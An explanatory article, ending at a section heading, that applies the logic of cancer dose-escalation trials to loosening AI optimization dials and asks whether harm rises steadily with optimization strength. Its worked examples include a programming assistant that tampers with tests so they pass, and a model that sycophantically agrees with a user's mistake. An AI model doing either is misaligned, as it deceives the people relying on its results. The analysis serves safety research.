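# Does AI harm rise steadily with optimization strength? Testing the central assumption of dose-finding

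## Dose-escalation trials and their use as a model for loosening AI constraints

A dose-escalation trial is a clinical trial designed to find the highest dose of a drug that patients can tolerate. Doctors give a low dose to a few patients and watch for serious side effects. If they see few or none, they give the next patients a higher dose, and they stop raising it when serious side effects become too common. These trials are part of phase I of drug development, when a new treatment is often first given to people, and cancer researchers use them heavily. They are designed on the assumption that a higher dose is never less toxic than a lower one.

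In 2022 a commenter on the internet forum LessWrong suggested a similar procedure for AI systems, in which designers let a system depart slightly from known safe behaviour, then a little further, and so on. Whether this can work depends on how the harm from the system changes as designers loosen its constraints.

### How a dose-escalation trial runs

The trial team first draws up a list of doses. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 197 phase I trials with a median of five dose levels. The lowest dose is one that looks safe based on animal toxicology or experience with the drug in other diseases, according to *A new pragmatic design for dose escalation in phase 1 clinical trials*. Later doses traditionally rise by a fixed series of shrinking percentages, which *Principles of dose finding studies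 in cancer* (Jaki, Clive and Weir, 2013) gives as 100, 67, 50 and 40%, then 33% for every further step. A trial that starts at 10 milligrams would go on to roughly 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 milligrams.

The team also decides in advance which side effects will count against a dose. These dose-limiting toxicities are, roughly, adverse events bad enough to impair the patient's usual activities and require treatment. The team usually decides whether to escalate based on the first cycle of treatment, because waiting longer would prolong the trial. Jaki and colleagues point out that milder, cumulative or late side effects are also informative, but the usual designs ignore them.

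A dose-escalation trial aims to find the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose whose probability of dose-limiting toxicity stays within a chosen limit. That limit is usually around 20–33%, according to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*. Trials accept this much risk because the patients typically have late-stage cancer that other therapies have failed to control. Oncologists also commonly assume that a drug which kills cells works better as it becomes more toxic, so the highest tolerable dose should also be the most effective one. A trial therefore also fails if it stops at too low a dose.

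The most common rule for climbing the list is the 3+3 design, which goes back at least to a clinical pharmacology course in Brussels in May 1972. Three patients receive the starting dose, one at a time and at least a week apart. What happens next depends on how many of them have a dose-limiting toxicity:

- If none does, the next three patients get the next dose up.
- If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The trial moves up if all three of the new patients are free of dose-limiting toxicity, and otherwise stops.
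- If two or three do, the trial stops.

In most versions, the maximum tolerated dose is then the dose just below the one that stopped the trial. In some versions, investigators first treat more patients at that lower dose.

The rule has survived largely because it is easy to explain and needs no statistician. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, a review covering 2020 to 2022, reports that it still accounts for 74% of trials, down from 88% in an earlier review. But the rule relies on little evidence. Jaki and colleagues calculate that when one of three patients has a dose-limiting toxicity, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.8% to 90.6%. The rule escalates 60% of the time at a dose with a true toxicity risk of 25%, and still does so 17% of the time when the risk is 50%. Each decision also uses only the results at the current dose, which is why O'Quigley and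 Zohar (2006), in *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies*, call the design "memoryless".

The continual reassessment method, the best-known alternative, uses all the results so far. The team sets a target risk, say 20%, and guesses the risk of each dose. A simple model turns these guesses into an adjustable curve, which always rises with dose because the guesses do. In one common version, a dose with a guessed risk of *p* has an estimated risk of *p* to the power *a*, where *a* is the same for every dose. After each patient or cohort, the team updates *a* from all the data, which shifts the whole curve up or down, and gives the next patient the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target.

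O'Quigley and Zohar illustrate this with a simulated trial of six doses, whose true risks of toxicity rise from 3% at the lowest through 22% and 45% to 95% at the highest. The target is 20%. The first nine patients, three at each of the three lowest doses, have no toxicities at levels 1 and 2 and two at level 3. On the fitted curve, the estimated risk is about 15% at level 2 and about 32% at level 3, so the tenth patient gets level 2. That patient has no toxicity, and the estimate for level 2 falls to 13%. All the remaining patients also get level 2, and after sixteen patients its estimated risk is 21%, with a 90% confidence interval from 7% to 39%. A 3+3 trial with the same first nine results would have picked the same dose, but with only three patients treated at it.

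### The dials on an AI system

The AI counterpart of the dose is optimization strength, or how hard the designers push a system towards a high score. A policy is a system's way of choosing outputs, which can be written as a probability for each possible output. The designers start from a base policy, usually a language model trained to imitate human text. The score, called the proxy reward, is a number they can measure, and it stands in for the true reward, which is what they want. For a programming assistant, the proxy might be the share of automatic tests a program passes, and the true reward might be whether the program does its job. The two mostly agree on ordinary outputs, but the worry is about outputs that score well for the wrong reason.

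Three dials recur in the research on this problem.

The first is a KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far a policy's output distribution has moved from that of the base policy. For a policy π and a base policy π₀ it is the sum, over all outputs *y*, of π(*y*) ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)], and its unit is the nat. If the base policy splits evenly between two answers and the new policy always gives the first, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. If the new policy always gives an answer that the base policy gives one time in a thousand, it is about 6.9. Under a KL penalty, training maximizes the expected proxy reward minus β times the KL divergence. A large β keeps the system close to the base policy. **A smaller β means stronger optimization.**

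A quantilizer, the second dial, ranks the base policy's possible actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to how likely the base policy was to take each one. With *q* = 1 it simply is the base policy. With *q* = 0.01 it draws from the best-scoring 1%. **A smaller *q* means stronger optimization.**

Best-of-n is the simplest dial to build. The system draws *n* outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Here the number runs the intuitive way: *n* = 1 gives the base policy back, and **a larger *n* means stronger optimization.**

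Raising the dose means lowering β, lowering *q* or raising *n*. The same setting can also represent different optimization strengths in different systems, just as 10 milligrams can be a high dose of one drug and a low dose of another. For instance, doubling every proxy reward has the same effect on training as halving β.

### Two meanings of harm

Trial teams measure toxicity by counting the patients who have events of a type specified beforehand. Harm from an AI system can be defined similarly, as the probability of a specified harmful event such as leaking a password or deleting a file. It can also mean a loss of true reward, which is how much worse the system's outputs are, on average, than those of the base policy. Experiments often measure this loss with a separate "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. Plotting either measure against optimization strength gives a harm curve,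 and the two curves may differ in shape.

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a programming assistant faces a hard task. In 90% of its attempts the program fails the tests. In 9.9% the program works and passes nearly all of them. In the remaining 0.1% the assistant tampers with the tests so that everything passes. The proxy reward therefore ranks tampering first, working code second and failure last. Let the true reward be 1 for working code, 0 for failure and −1 for tampering. Best-of-n then gives these results:

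| Outputs drawn (*n*) | Probability of tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.63 |
| 40 | 3.9% | 0.91 |
| 200 | 18% | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.26 |

The probability of tampering rises at every step, so harm in the first sense is monotone, meaning that it never falls as optimization gets stronger. Harm in the second sense falls before it rises. The average true reward climbs steeply at first, because more draws make it likelier that at least one program works, and it falls only once tampered outputs begin to replace honest ones. Testers who measured only the average would choose *n* = 40, where tampering is already 39 times as common as in the base policy. The shape of the curve depends partly on which outcomes are counted and how heavily they are weighted. If the true reward of tampering were −1,000, as it might be for an event that destroys a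 company's data, the average would fall from the first step.

### A proposal to escalate KL divergence

The stepwise plan for AI came up in the comments on Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists many reasons to expect that powerful AI will kill everyone. One is that humanity must get alignment (making an AI's aims match its makers' intentions) right on the first critical try, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. A commenter posting as John Schulman objected that several of the arguments assume a single drastic act far outside anything in the AI's training. Schulman thought it much safer to deploy AI iteratively, with slightly higher stakes, longer tasks and more autonomy each time, and to have each system help supervise its successor before the successor gets any power. A cofounder of OpenAI is also named John Schulman. Zvi (2024), in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast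 with OpenAI's John Schulman*, describes him as leading the post-training of the company's then-current models.

A commenter with the username Vaniver doubted that abilities grow smoothly enough for this. A neural network learning to multiply, for example, might memorize a larger and larger times table and then learn the general method, at which point the range of numbers it could multiply would jump. Schulman granted that capabilities sometimes emerge abruptly but held that gradual deployment is still much safer than one unprecedented leap. He suggested gradually increasing the amount of work an AI may do without close supervision, or the KL divergence between the new policy and "a known-to-be-safe policy". Vaniver agreed that this would be safer if it were available, but worried that even a small limit on KL divergence might allow an unsafe policy.

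Yudkowsky raised a different objection, asking what such a cautious system could usefully do before a less careful developer destroyed the world. Schulman's answer was safety research and setting up regulatory bodies and monitoring systems. Their dispute is about whether the careful route is fast enough to matter. It doesn't settle whether the steps themselves are safe, which dose-finding can help answer.

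The KL proposal takes up one parenthesis in a forum comment, and Schulman gave no step size, measure of harm or rule for stopping. Schulman's wording suggests a gradually rising limit on KL divergence from a fixed safe policy. Vaniver restated the idea as a limit on each change to the policy, which would let the starting point move along with the system. These plans are quite different because the KL divergences of successive changes do not simply add up. Suppose a system's output is a number that follows a bell curve, and each change shifts the average by one standard deviation while leaving the spread alone. Each change then has a divergence of half a nat, but ten in the same direction end up 50 nats from the original policy, not the 5 that addition would give. The fixed version is closer to a drug trial, since a trial measures every dose from zero.

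### From patients to test runs

With that choice made, the parts of a trial find their counterparts fairly easily:

| Dose-escalation trial | Stepwise loosening of an AI system |
|---|---|
| Dose | Setting of the dial (β, *q*, *n* or a KL budget) |
| Low starting dose | Setting close to the base policy |
| Cohort of patients | Test run: a batch of outputs or tasks at one setting |
| Dose-limiting toxicity | Harmful event that the testers specify in advance |
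| Maximum tolerated dose | Strongest setting whose harm stays within the limit |

AI testing has an advantage over dose-escalation trials in sample size. If three patients have no dose-limiting toxicity, the true risk could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. A test run can easily contain 3,000 outputs, and if all of them are clean, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 0.1%. AI developers can therefore avoid the worst statistical weakness of the 3+3 design, provided that the test tasks resemble real use and the testers recognize harm when they see it. These are serious conditions, because a test run would miss harm that appears only after months of use, just as the first treatment cycle misses late toxicities. The weakest setting may also be unsafe. Jaki and colleagues sketch a trial in which every available dose is too toxic, and AI testers would face the same problem if the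 base policy were harmful on its own.

A larger test run does not show what will happen at the next setting. To predict that, both trialists and AI testers depend on the shape of the curve relating harm to dose or setting. Another of the sketches by Jaki and colleagues has four doses, with hardly any toxicity at the lower two and a toxicity risk near 100% at the upper two. This fits the basic assumption that toxicity rises with dose, which oncologists routinely make for cell-killing drugs. But a team raising the dose one step at a time would get two reassuring results and then harm nearly everyone in the third cohort. In a drug trial, that would be a few patients who had consented to the risk, whereas the first bad setting of an AI system might do damage that nobody can confine to a test.

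Stepwise loosening thus depends on two properties of the harm curve. The curve should be monotone, so that harm at one setting is a reason to avoid all stronger ones and a clean result is a reason to trust all weaker ones. It should also be gradual, rising by no more than a known factor between neighbouring settings, so that harm is first detected while it is still small. The question is whether harm from AI systems, in either of its two senses, has these properties.

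## What escalation designs infer from monotone toxicity

If toxicity is monotone, a trial team can infer from a tolerable dose that all lower doses are tolerable, and from a toxic dose that all higher doses are toxic. These inferences are logically equivalent, because both mean that no toxic dose lies below a tolerable one.

O'Quigley and Zohar state the assumption for a single patient. Someone who has a dose-limiting toxicity at one dose would also have had one at any higher dose, and someone who tolerates a dose would have tolerated any lower one. Each patient then has a threshold dose at which toxicity begins, and the risk at a given dose is the share of patients whose threshold is at or below that dose.

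Dose-finding designs use only the risk across all patients, which can rise with the dose even if some individuals do better on more of the drug. Suppose one patient in three reacts badly to 10 milligrams but not to 20, while the other two react badly only to 20. The overall risk still rises from a third to two thirds. This matters for AI because a system may well get a particular task wrong at a weak setting and right at a stronger one. Both inferences still hold in that case, as long as the overall rate of harm doesn't fall as the setting gets stronger.

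Assuming that harm rises steadily with optimization strength would save AI testers a lot of work. If 3,000 clean outputs put a 0.1% ceiling on the harm rate at one setting, that ceiling would also apply to every weaker setting, tested or not. A bad result would rule out every stronger setting.

### From a safe dose to the next one up

If 20 milligrams is safe, monotonicity implies that 10 is safe too and that the risk at 40 is at least as high as at 20. Neither inference helps a team decide whether to escalate to 40, because the team needs an upper limit on the risk at that dose.

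Testers can put a ceiling on harm at the next setting only if harm rises gradually. If it rises by at most a factor *k* from one setting to the next, and is at most *u* at the current setting, it is at most *ku* at the next. Testers who see no harm in *N* outputs can put harm below roughly 3/*N* with 95% confidence, so to keep the next setting under a limit *L*, they first need about 3*k*/*L* harmless outputs at the current one. With a limit of 1%, that is 3,000 outputs if *k* is 10 and 300,000 if *k* is 1,000. If *k* is unknown, no number is enough. Smaller steps make *k* smaller, unless harm jumps abruptly somewhere between the two settings.

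Drug trials fall far short of this standard. A team that wanted to keep the risk under 30%, and knew that each step at most doubled it, would need 19 patients without a dose-limiting toxicity before every step up, whereas the 3+3 design moves up after three. Teams escalate anyway because they already know something about the drug and accept that a few patients will be harmed.

Monotone toxicity can still rise abruptly, as in the curve Jaki and colleagues sketched, where two very toxic doses follow two safe ones. Risks of 2, 3, 1 and 2% at successive settings aren't monotone, but they change gradually, since no step more than doubles the risk. A team that knew about this limit could move up one setting at a time, but it couldn't infer from the 1% risk at the third setting that the two lower settings were equally safe.

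Toxicity seemed to rise abruptly with dose in a trial in Rennes, France, in January 2016. The drug, BIA 10-2474, blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's own cannabis-like substances. *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (2016) reports that 84 healthy volunteers had already taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams or repeated doses of up to 20 milligrams for ten days, with no severe adverse events. Six more then began taking 50 milligrams a day. One of them was hospitalized on the evening of the fifth day and later died. Four others developed neurological symptoms, and two of these still had trouble with coordination and memory when they left hospital.

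An expert committee convened by the French medicines agency, ANSM, attributed the accident to the total amount of drug taken over several days (*Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)*, 2016). Volunteers who had taken 200 milligrams in total had no serious reaction, and those who fell ill had taken 250 to 300. The committee wrote that the accident happened "as if something gave way". The body also seemed to clear the drug more slowly at high doses, so that exposure rose faster than the dose.

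The committee criticized the last step, from 20 to 50 milligrams, as too abrupt, since the earlier steps had only doubled the dose. But another doubling might not have helped. If harm depends on the total dose, volunteers on 40 milligrams a day would still have passed a total of 250 milligrams on the seventh day.

Whether toxicity looks monotone also depends on how the team measures the dose. Six people had taken 100 milligrams at once without serious harm, so toxicity seems to fall as the daily dose rises from 50 to 100 milligrams, but it rises with the total dose.

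The trial also includes an inference from higher doses to a lower one. Two volunteers on 10 milligrams a day briefly had blurred vision. The investigators judged these episodes irrelevant, and the committee's report adds that nobody on a higher dose had them. If toxicity is monotone, their absence at higher doses is a fair reason to suspect a cause other than the drug.

Harm must also appear in time for the team to act on it. Peltz and Glenn, in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*, recount a 1993 trial in which 15 people with hepatitis B were to take the antiviral drug fialuridine for six months. For eight weeks the treatment worked well and caused few adverse events. By week 13 the investigators had stopped the trial. Seven participants developed liver failure; five of them died and two needed transplants. An earlier pilot study had treated 43 patients for two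 or four weeks and found no liver damage on initial examination, according to *TGN1412*, an article mainly about a different trial disaster. A dose-finding team that judged each dose on its first four weeks would probably have passed fialuridine and moved on to a higher dose. A gradual rise in harm with dose would not have protected its patients, because the team would have checked for harm too early.

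### Where the assumption enters each design

The 3+3 design uses no dose-toxicity curve, but its stopping rule assumes monotonicity. Once two patients at a dose have had dose-limiting toxicities, the team never tries a higher one. In the version that O'Quigley and Zohar describe, the team then moves down until it finds a dose with at most one toxicity in six patients. Both rules make sense only if toxicity rises with dose. So does the goal of finding the highest tolerable dose. If toxicity could fall again, that dose might lie above a toxic one, and a team escalating step by step would have to harm people to reach it. Monotonicity doesn't justify moving up after three patients have had no dose-limiting toxicities, because that step relies on toxicity rising gradually.

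The continual reassessment method fits a curve in which toxicity rises with dose, so a result at one dose changes the estimates at all the others. In the simulated six-dose trial from the previous section, the tenth patient had no toxicity at level 2, which lowered the estimated risk at every level, including levels 4 to 6, which no patient had taken. The estimate for level 4 fell from 47% to 45%, although its true risk was 60%.

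Such a curve gives the team an estimate for the next dose up, but it depends heavily on the guesses. Suppose the clinicians guess risks of 10% and 20% for two neighbouring doses, and use the version of the method that raises every guess to the same power *a*. If the estimated risk at the lower dose is 1% once the data are in, then *a* is 2, and the estimate for the higher dose has to be 4%, even if the true risk there is 60%. By writing down 10% and 20%, the clinicians have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the curve is gradual.

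Some versions have a second parameter, so that the data can also adjust the steepness. Wheeler and colleagues report that one-parameter curves tend to climb faster and put patients at higher risk, while two-parameter curves capture the overall shape better but may take longer to find the maximum tolerated dose. Even a two-parameter curve can't turn downwards, because its slope in the standard formula is an exponential, which is always positive. *A nonparametric Bayesian continual reassessment method in single-agent dose-finding studies* (Tang, Wang and Ye, 2018) drops the formula and allows any curve, even one with sudden jumps, provided that it never falls.

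### Isotonic regression

Some newer designs use simple rules during the trial and leave statistical estimation until the end. In the Bayesian optimal interval design, the team compares the toxicity rate at the current dose with a fixed interval around the target. With a target of 30% and six patients at a dose, the team raises the dose after at most one toxicity and lowers it after three or more. It then chooses the maximum tolerated dose by isotonic regression (Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando, 2025, *Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials*). This method replaces the observed rates with the best-fitting rates that never fall as the dose rises.

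The usual procedure is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which *A non-parametric framework for estimating threshold limit values* sets out. The statistician looks for two neighbouring doses in the wrong order, replaces both rates with their weighted average, and repeats this until nothing is out of order. Suppose AI testers try five settings, with the same number of outputs at each, and find these rates of harm:

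| | Setting 1 (weakest) | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Setting 4 | Setting 5 (strongest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 2% | 8% | 1% | 3% | 40% |
| After pooling settings 2 and 3 | 2% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 3% | 40% |
| After adding setting 4 to the pool | 2% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 40% |

The 8 and the 1 are in the wrong order, so both become their average, 4.5. That is still more than the 3 at setting 4, so all three values become their average, 4.

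Whether this is an improvement depends on why the rates were out of order. In a drug trial, the most likely reason is chance. *Extensions of the mTPI and TEQR designs to include non-monotone efficacy* points out that small cohorts can produce falling rates even when the true toxicity rises. If two doses have true risks of 10% and 20%, and three patients take each, the lower dose will show more toxicities than the higher one about 15% of the time. Averaging is then a sensible correction. But if the AI testers ran 3,000 outputs at each setting, they saw 240 harmful ones at setting 2 and 30 at setting 3. That difference is far too large to be chance, so averaging has nearly halved the estimated harm at setting 2 to correct a drop that was real.

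Smoothing can lead to a bad recommendation. *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions* gives a rule for picking the dose whose smoothed rate is closest to the target. If several doses tie, the rule picks the highest of them when their rate is below the target and the lowest when it is above. With a target of 3.5%, settings 2, 3 and 4 tie at 4%, so the rule picks setting 2, the seemingly cautious choice, even though its observed rate of 8% was the worst of the three.

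Other weights can hide even more. Wakayama and colleagues describe weighting each rate by the inverse of its variance, which gives more influence to rates near zero. With large test runs of equal size, the five rates would become roughly 1.9, 1.9, 1.9, 3 and 40%, and the 8% would almost vanish. They object that the estimates and weights are unstable when there are few patients. They replace isotonic regression with a fitted dose-response curve, which improved the choice of dose by about 6% on average in their simulations, but that curve always rises too. AI testers with thousands of outputs per setting should look at the raw rates before smoothing them.

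### Toxicity and response in 115 papers

In *Is more better?* (2021), Brock, Homer and colleagues checked the assumption of monotone toxicity against published results. They started from an earlier review of 1,712 cancer dose-finding papers published between 2008 and mid-2014. They took the 92 that used model-based designs such as continual reassessment, and added a random 30 of those that used rule-based designs such as 3+3. Of these 122 papers, 115 reported results for each dose. Where a trial's doses had no clear ranking, they split them into sets that could be clearly ranked. This gave 155 series of doses with toxicity results and 93 with response results, where a response means that the cancer shrank by a standard amount or disappeared. A typical series had four doses.

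Brock and colleagues fitted a separate Emax model to each series because trials differed in their patients and in how they defined dose-limiting toxicity. An Emax model is an S-shaped curve with four parameters, which set its lowest and highest levels, its position and its steepness. It can rise, fall or stay flat, and it can level off below 100%. They defined the height of the curve as the fitted probability at the highest dose minus that at the lowest.

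Toxicity mostly rose with dose. Most curve heights were positive in every class of treatment, and the curves looked steepest for chemotherapy and for inhibitors, which block a particular molecule. A few series were flat or fell slightly. Response mostly did not rise with dose, and its curve heights clustered around zero in the most common treatments, including chemotherapy. Many series were tiny, some with fewer than ten patients, and a standard fitting method often failed on them. The main results come from a Bayesian version with weak prior assumptions, which worked every time.

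Brock and colleagues conclude that trials risk recommending needlessly high doses, because raising the dose until toxicity appears may add harm without adding benefit. They cite a large trial of the cancer drug pembrolizumab that gave about 345 patients 2 milligrams per kilogram and a similar number 10 milligrams per kilogram. Survival was very similar in the two groups. They propose using both toxicity and response to choose the dose.

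For AI, these results bear on the second sense of harm, the loss of true reward. That loss depends on both the damage a system does and the benefit it brings, and in these trials their counterparts, toxicity and efficacy, did not rise together. So even with good reason to expect more damage at stronger settings, we could not infer from that alone how the net loss changes with optimization strength.

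The toxicity result is weaker evidence for monotonicity than it looks. Brock and colleagues acknowledge that it may be partly self-fulfilling, because teams raise the dose when they see no unacceptable toxicity and stop or retreat when they do. Under the 3+3 rule, a team moves past a dose only if none of three patients or one of six had toxicity, a rate of at most 17%. The trial stops at a dose if at least two of six did, a rate of at least 33%. A drug with the same risk at every dose would therefore look more toxic at the last dose than at earlier ones. Only 39 of the 155 toxicity series come from rule-based designs, but model-based designs also steer away from doses that look toxic. Few trials collect much data above a toxic dose, so they would be unlikely to detect a fall in toxicity there. Brock and colleagues point out that this bias doesn't explain the flat response curves.

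The Emax model is also limited because its curve can't rise and then fall. Fitted to rates of 2, 8, 1 and 3%, it would give a flat or gently falling line with no peak. The height compares only the two ends of the curve, so it can't show whether a rise came in one step or several. Brock and colleagues therefore provide decent evidence that toxicity is usually higher at the top of the tested range than at the bottom, but they did not test whether it rises throughout that range or how gradually.

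### Why cell-killing drugs are a special case

Besides such data, oncologists have a causal reason to expect monotone toxicity from chemotherapy. The drugs damage tumours and healthy tissue alike, so a larger dose should harm both more. *A flexible dose-response modeling framework based on continuous toxicity outcomes* (Lee, 2023) describes toxicity as a precondition for any effect on the tumour.

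This reasoning doesn't necessarily apply to drugs that work differently. O'Quigley and Zohar suggest the assumption may need questioning for immunological therapies. Brock and colleagues have little data on these. Of their 155 toxicity series, 8 concern monoclonal antibodies and 4 concern drugs that modify the immune system. Some drug effects reverse as the dose rises. Stimulating the body's cannabinoid system reduces anxiety at low doses and increases it at high ones, according to the committee that investigated the Rennes accident.

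Drug combinations pose a more basic problem, because monotonicity requires ranking the doses. Brock and colleagues give the example of 10 milligrams of drug A with 20 of drug B, against 20 of A with 10 of B. Neither is the higher dose, although 20 of each is higher than both. Trialists can still assume that toxicity rises when they increase one drug and hold the other fixed. *Bayesian Design for Identifying Cohort-Specific Optimal Dose Combinations Based on Multiple Endpoints* describes a lung cancer trial in which the statisticians made that assumption and worked with four possible orderings of the combinations. A team that wants to escalate also has two candidates for the next step up, because it can raise either drug, as in the designs that *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs* covers.

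AI developers who change two settings at once would face the same difficulty. If they halve β but cut *n* from 100 to 10, the new combination is neither clearly stronger nor clearly weaker than the old one, so finding no harm at one is no evidence about the other.

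## When loosening a KL penalty or narrowing a quantile must increase harm

Strengthening optimization through a single parameter moves probability from outputs with low proxy reward to outputs with high proxy reward. Harm rises if the outputs that gain probability are more harmful than those that lose it, and falls if they are less harmful. This relationship can be stated exactly for the KL penalty, the quantilizer and best-of-n. It shows only whether harm rises or falls, and bounding how much harm can grow per step requires a separate argument.

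### The KL-penalized policy

Training under a KL penalty has a known ideal result. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means stronger optimization. The policy that best trades proxy reward against KL divergence gives each output *y* a probability proportional to

π₀(*y*) × exp(λ*r*(*y*)),

where *r* is the proxy reward. At λ = 0 this is the base policy π₀.

Now raise λ by a tiny amount ε. The weight of each output grows by a factor of about 1 + ε*r*(*y*). The probabilities must still add up to 1, so dividing by the new total leaves each output with its old probability times 1 + ε(*r*(*y*) − *m*), where *m* is the current average proxy reward. Outputs that score above average gain probability and the rest lose it. If *h*(*y*) is the harm from output *y*, expected harm changes by ε times the average of *h*(*y*)(*r*(*y*) − *m*). That average is the covariance of harm and proxy reward, so

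rate of change of expected harm in λ = Cov(*h*, *r*), taken under the current policy.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove this for any bounded measure of harm.

Replacing *h* with *r* shows that, as λ increases, the average proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the same identity and finds that, in the model it analyses, the variance shrinks roughly as 1/λ², so the proxy reward levels off. The KL divergence rises at λ times the variance. Both therefore rise with λ unless every output has the same score. Plotting harm against KL divergence instead of λ changes the spacing of the settings but not their order, so whether harm rises or falls is the same question for a plan that raises a KL budget.

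The covariance of harm and proxy reward need not be positive. If harm is an event that either happens or doesn't, with probability *p*, the covariance equals *p*(1 − *p*) times the amount by which the average proxy reward of harmful outputs exceeds that of harmless ones. Lowering β therefore increases harm while harmful outputs score better on average, and reduces it once they score worse. In the earlier programming assistant example, tampering had the highest proxy reward, so lowering β could only make it more common.

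Shapira and colleagues also construct a case in which the direction reverses. All harmful outputs have a proxy reward of 1. Most harmless outputs score 0, but a few score more than 1. For example, suppose a user states a mistaken belief. The base policy agrees with the mistake in 10% of its answers, which score 1. It corrects the user clumsily in 89%, which score 0, and very well in 1%, which score 2.

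| λ | β | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average score of corrections | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no optimization | 0 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 22% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 34% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.42 | 1.45 | 1.64 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.61 | 1.80 | 1.94 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4.18 | 1.93 | 1.99 | 6% |

At first the policy mostly replaces clumsy corrections with agreement, because agreement scores higher and is ten times as common as good corrections. But each unit of λ also multiplies the ratio of good corrections to agreement by about 2.7. Harm peaks near λ = 2.24, where the policy gives clumsy and good corrections equally often, so their average score is 1, the same as for agreement. The proxy reward and the KL divergence rise throughout, so neither shows where harm peaks.

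The covariance at the base policy therefore predicts only how harm changes over the first small step. In this example it is positive, but a strong enough setting makes the system less harmful than the base policy. Testers can update the prediction at each setting by comparing the average proxy reward of the harmful and harmless outputs in the latest test run. They can't do this if the run contained no harmful outputs, which is when a team would normally escalate. Similarly, *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that a smaller λ slows a policy's drift into a set of hard cases, but that adjusting λ can't guarantee the direction of the drift without information about which cases those are.

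In principle, testers could also predict harm at every λ from the base policy alone, by drawing base outputs and reweighting them by exp(λ*r*). Shapira and colleagues show that the total change in harm equals the covariance of *h* and exp(λ*r*) under the base policy, divided by the average of exp(λ*r*). But as λ rises, rare outputs with high scores come to dominate the result, and a sample can miss them. A sample of 100 answers from the table's base policy has a 37% chance of containing no good correction. Testers who drew such a sample, with the other answers in their usual proportions, would predict agreement in 94% of answers at λ = 5, when the true figure is 6%. They could miss a rare harmful output in the same way.

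All of this describes the ideal policy, which training only approximates. Shapira and colleagues expect the approximation to be good when the training algorithm has nearly converged and the network is flexible enough. A commenter under the LessWrong post *explained simply quantilizers* writes that PPO, a standard algorithm for this kind of training, seems to have difficulty reaching the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence. If so, a trained system could depart from the predicted direction for reasons unrelated to the proxy reward.

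### One dial with opposite effects on different prompts

The covariance can be positive on one prompt and negative on another, even with the same proxy reward. Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's mistaken belief. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and says they think it can. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models trained to predict human preferences. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

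They then split the prompts by the sign of this gap and ran best-of-n on each group. Sycophancy rose with *n* where agreement scored better and fell with *n* where correction scored better. They had measured the gap on answers from a different base model, so it predicted the direction of change in answers that weren't used to calculate it. The gap is harder to interpret, because they obtained the two kinds of answer by giving the model different instructions, and they acknowledge that the reward models may have preferred a more encouraging style rather than agreement itself.

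When a team turns up the dial, whether harm rises or falls in testing predicts what will happen in real use only if the mix of tasks is similar. Expected harm over a set of prompts moves with the average of their covariances, so a few prompts on which harmful answers score much better can outweigh many on which they score slightly worse. Harm can therefore rise on one set of tasks and fall on another, even with the same system, proxy reward and dial. Average harm can also fall and then rise even if harm on each prompt moves in only one direction. This happens when the falling prompts respond to weak optimization and the rising ones only to strong optimization.

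### Narrowing a quantilizer

A quantilizer needs no exponentials. Give every base output a rank *u* from 0 to 1, so that *u* = 0.03 means that 3% of the base policy's probability lies on better-scoring outputs. Let *h*(*u*) be the average harm of outputs at rank *u*. A quantilizer with fraction *q* picks evenly from the ranks between 0 and *q*, so its expected harm is

*H*(*q*) = (1/*q*) × the integral of *h*(*u*) from *u* = 0 to *u* = *q*.

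The derivative of *H*(*q*) is (*h*(*q*) − *H*(*q*))/*q*. Harm therefore rises as *q* shrinks exactly when *h*(*q*) is below *H*(*q*), that is, when the outputs at the cutoff are less harmful than the average of those above it.

The rule also holds for large steps. Harm at the old setting is a weighted average of the harm in the slice that the quantilizer gives up and the harm in what remains. **Narrowing *q* raises harm if the discarded slice is less harmful than the rest, and lowers harm if it is more harmful.**

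Suppose a programming assistant's best honest programs pass every test and make up the top 1% of its base outputs. Tampered programs rank in the next 1%, because the tampering always leaves one test failing. The rest are honest programs of lower quality. All the harm then lies between the top 1% and the top 2%.

| Fraction *q* | Actual probability of tampering | Upper limit from Taylor's bound |
|---|---|---|
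| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.015 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% |

As *q* decreases to 0.02, the quantilizer discards only harmless programs, so the share of tampered programs among the rest rises. Below 0.02, it discards only tampered programs, and harm falls to zero. A team that tested only *q* = 0.01 and assumed that harm never falls as optimization gets stronger would conclude that every weaker setting was safe, including the one at which half the programs are tampered with.

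### Taylor's bound on the quantilizer

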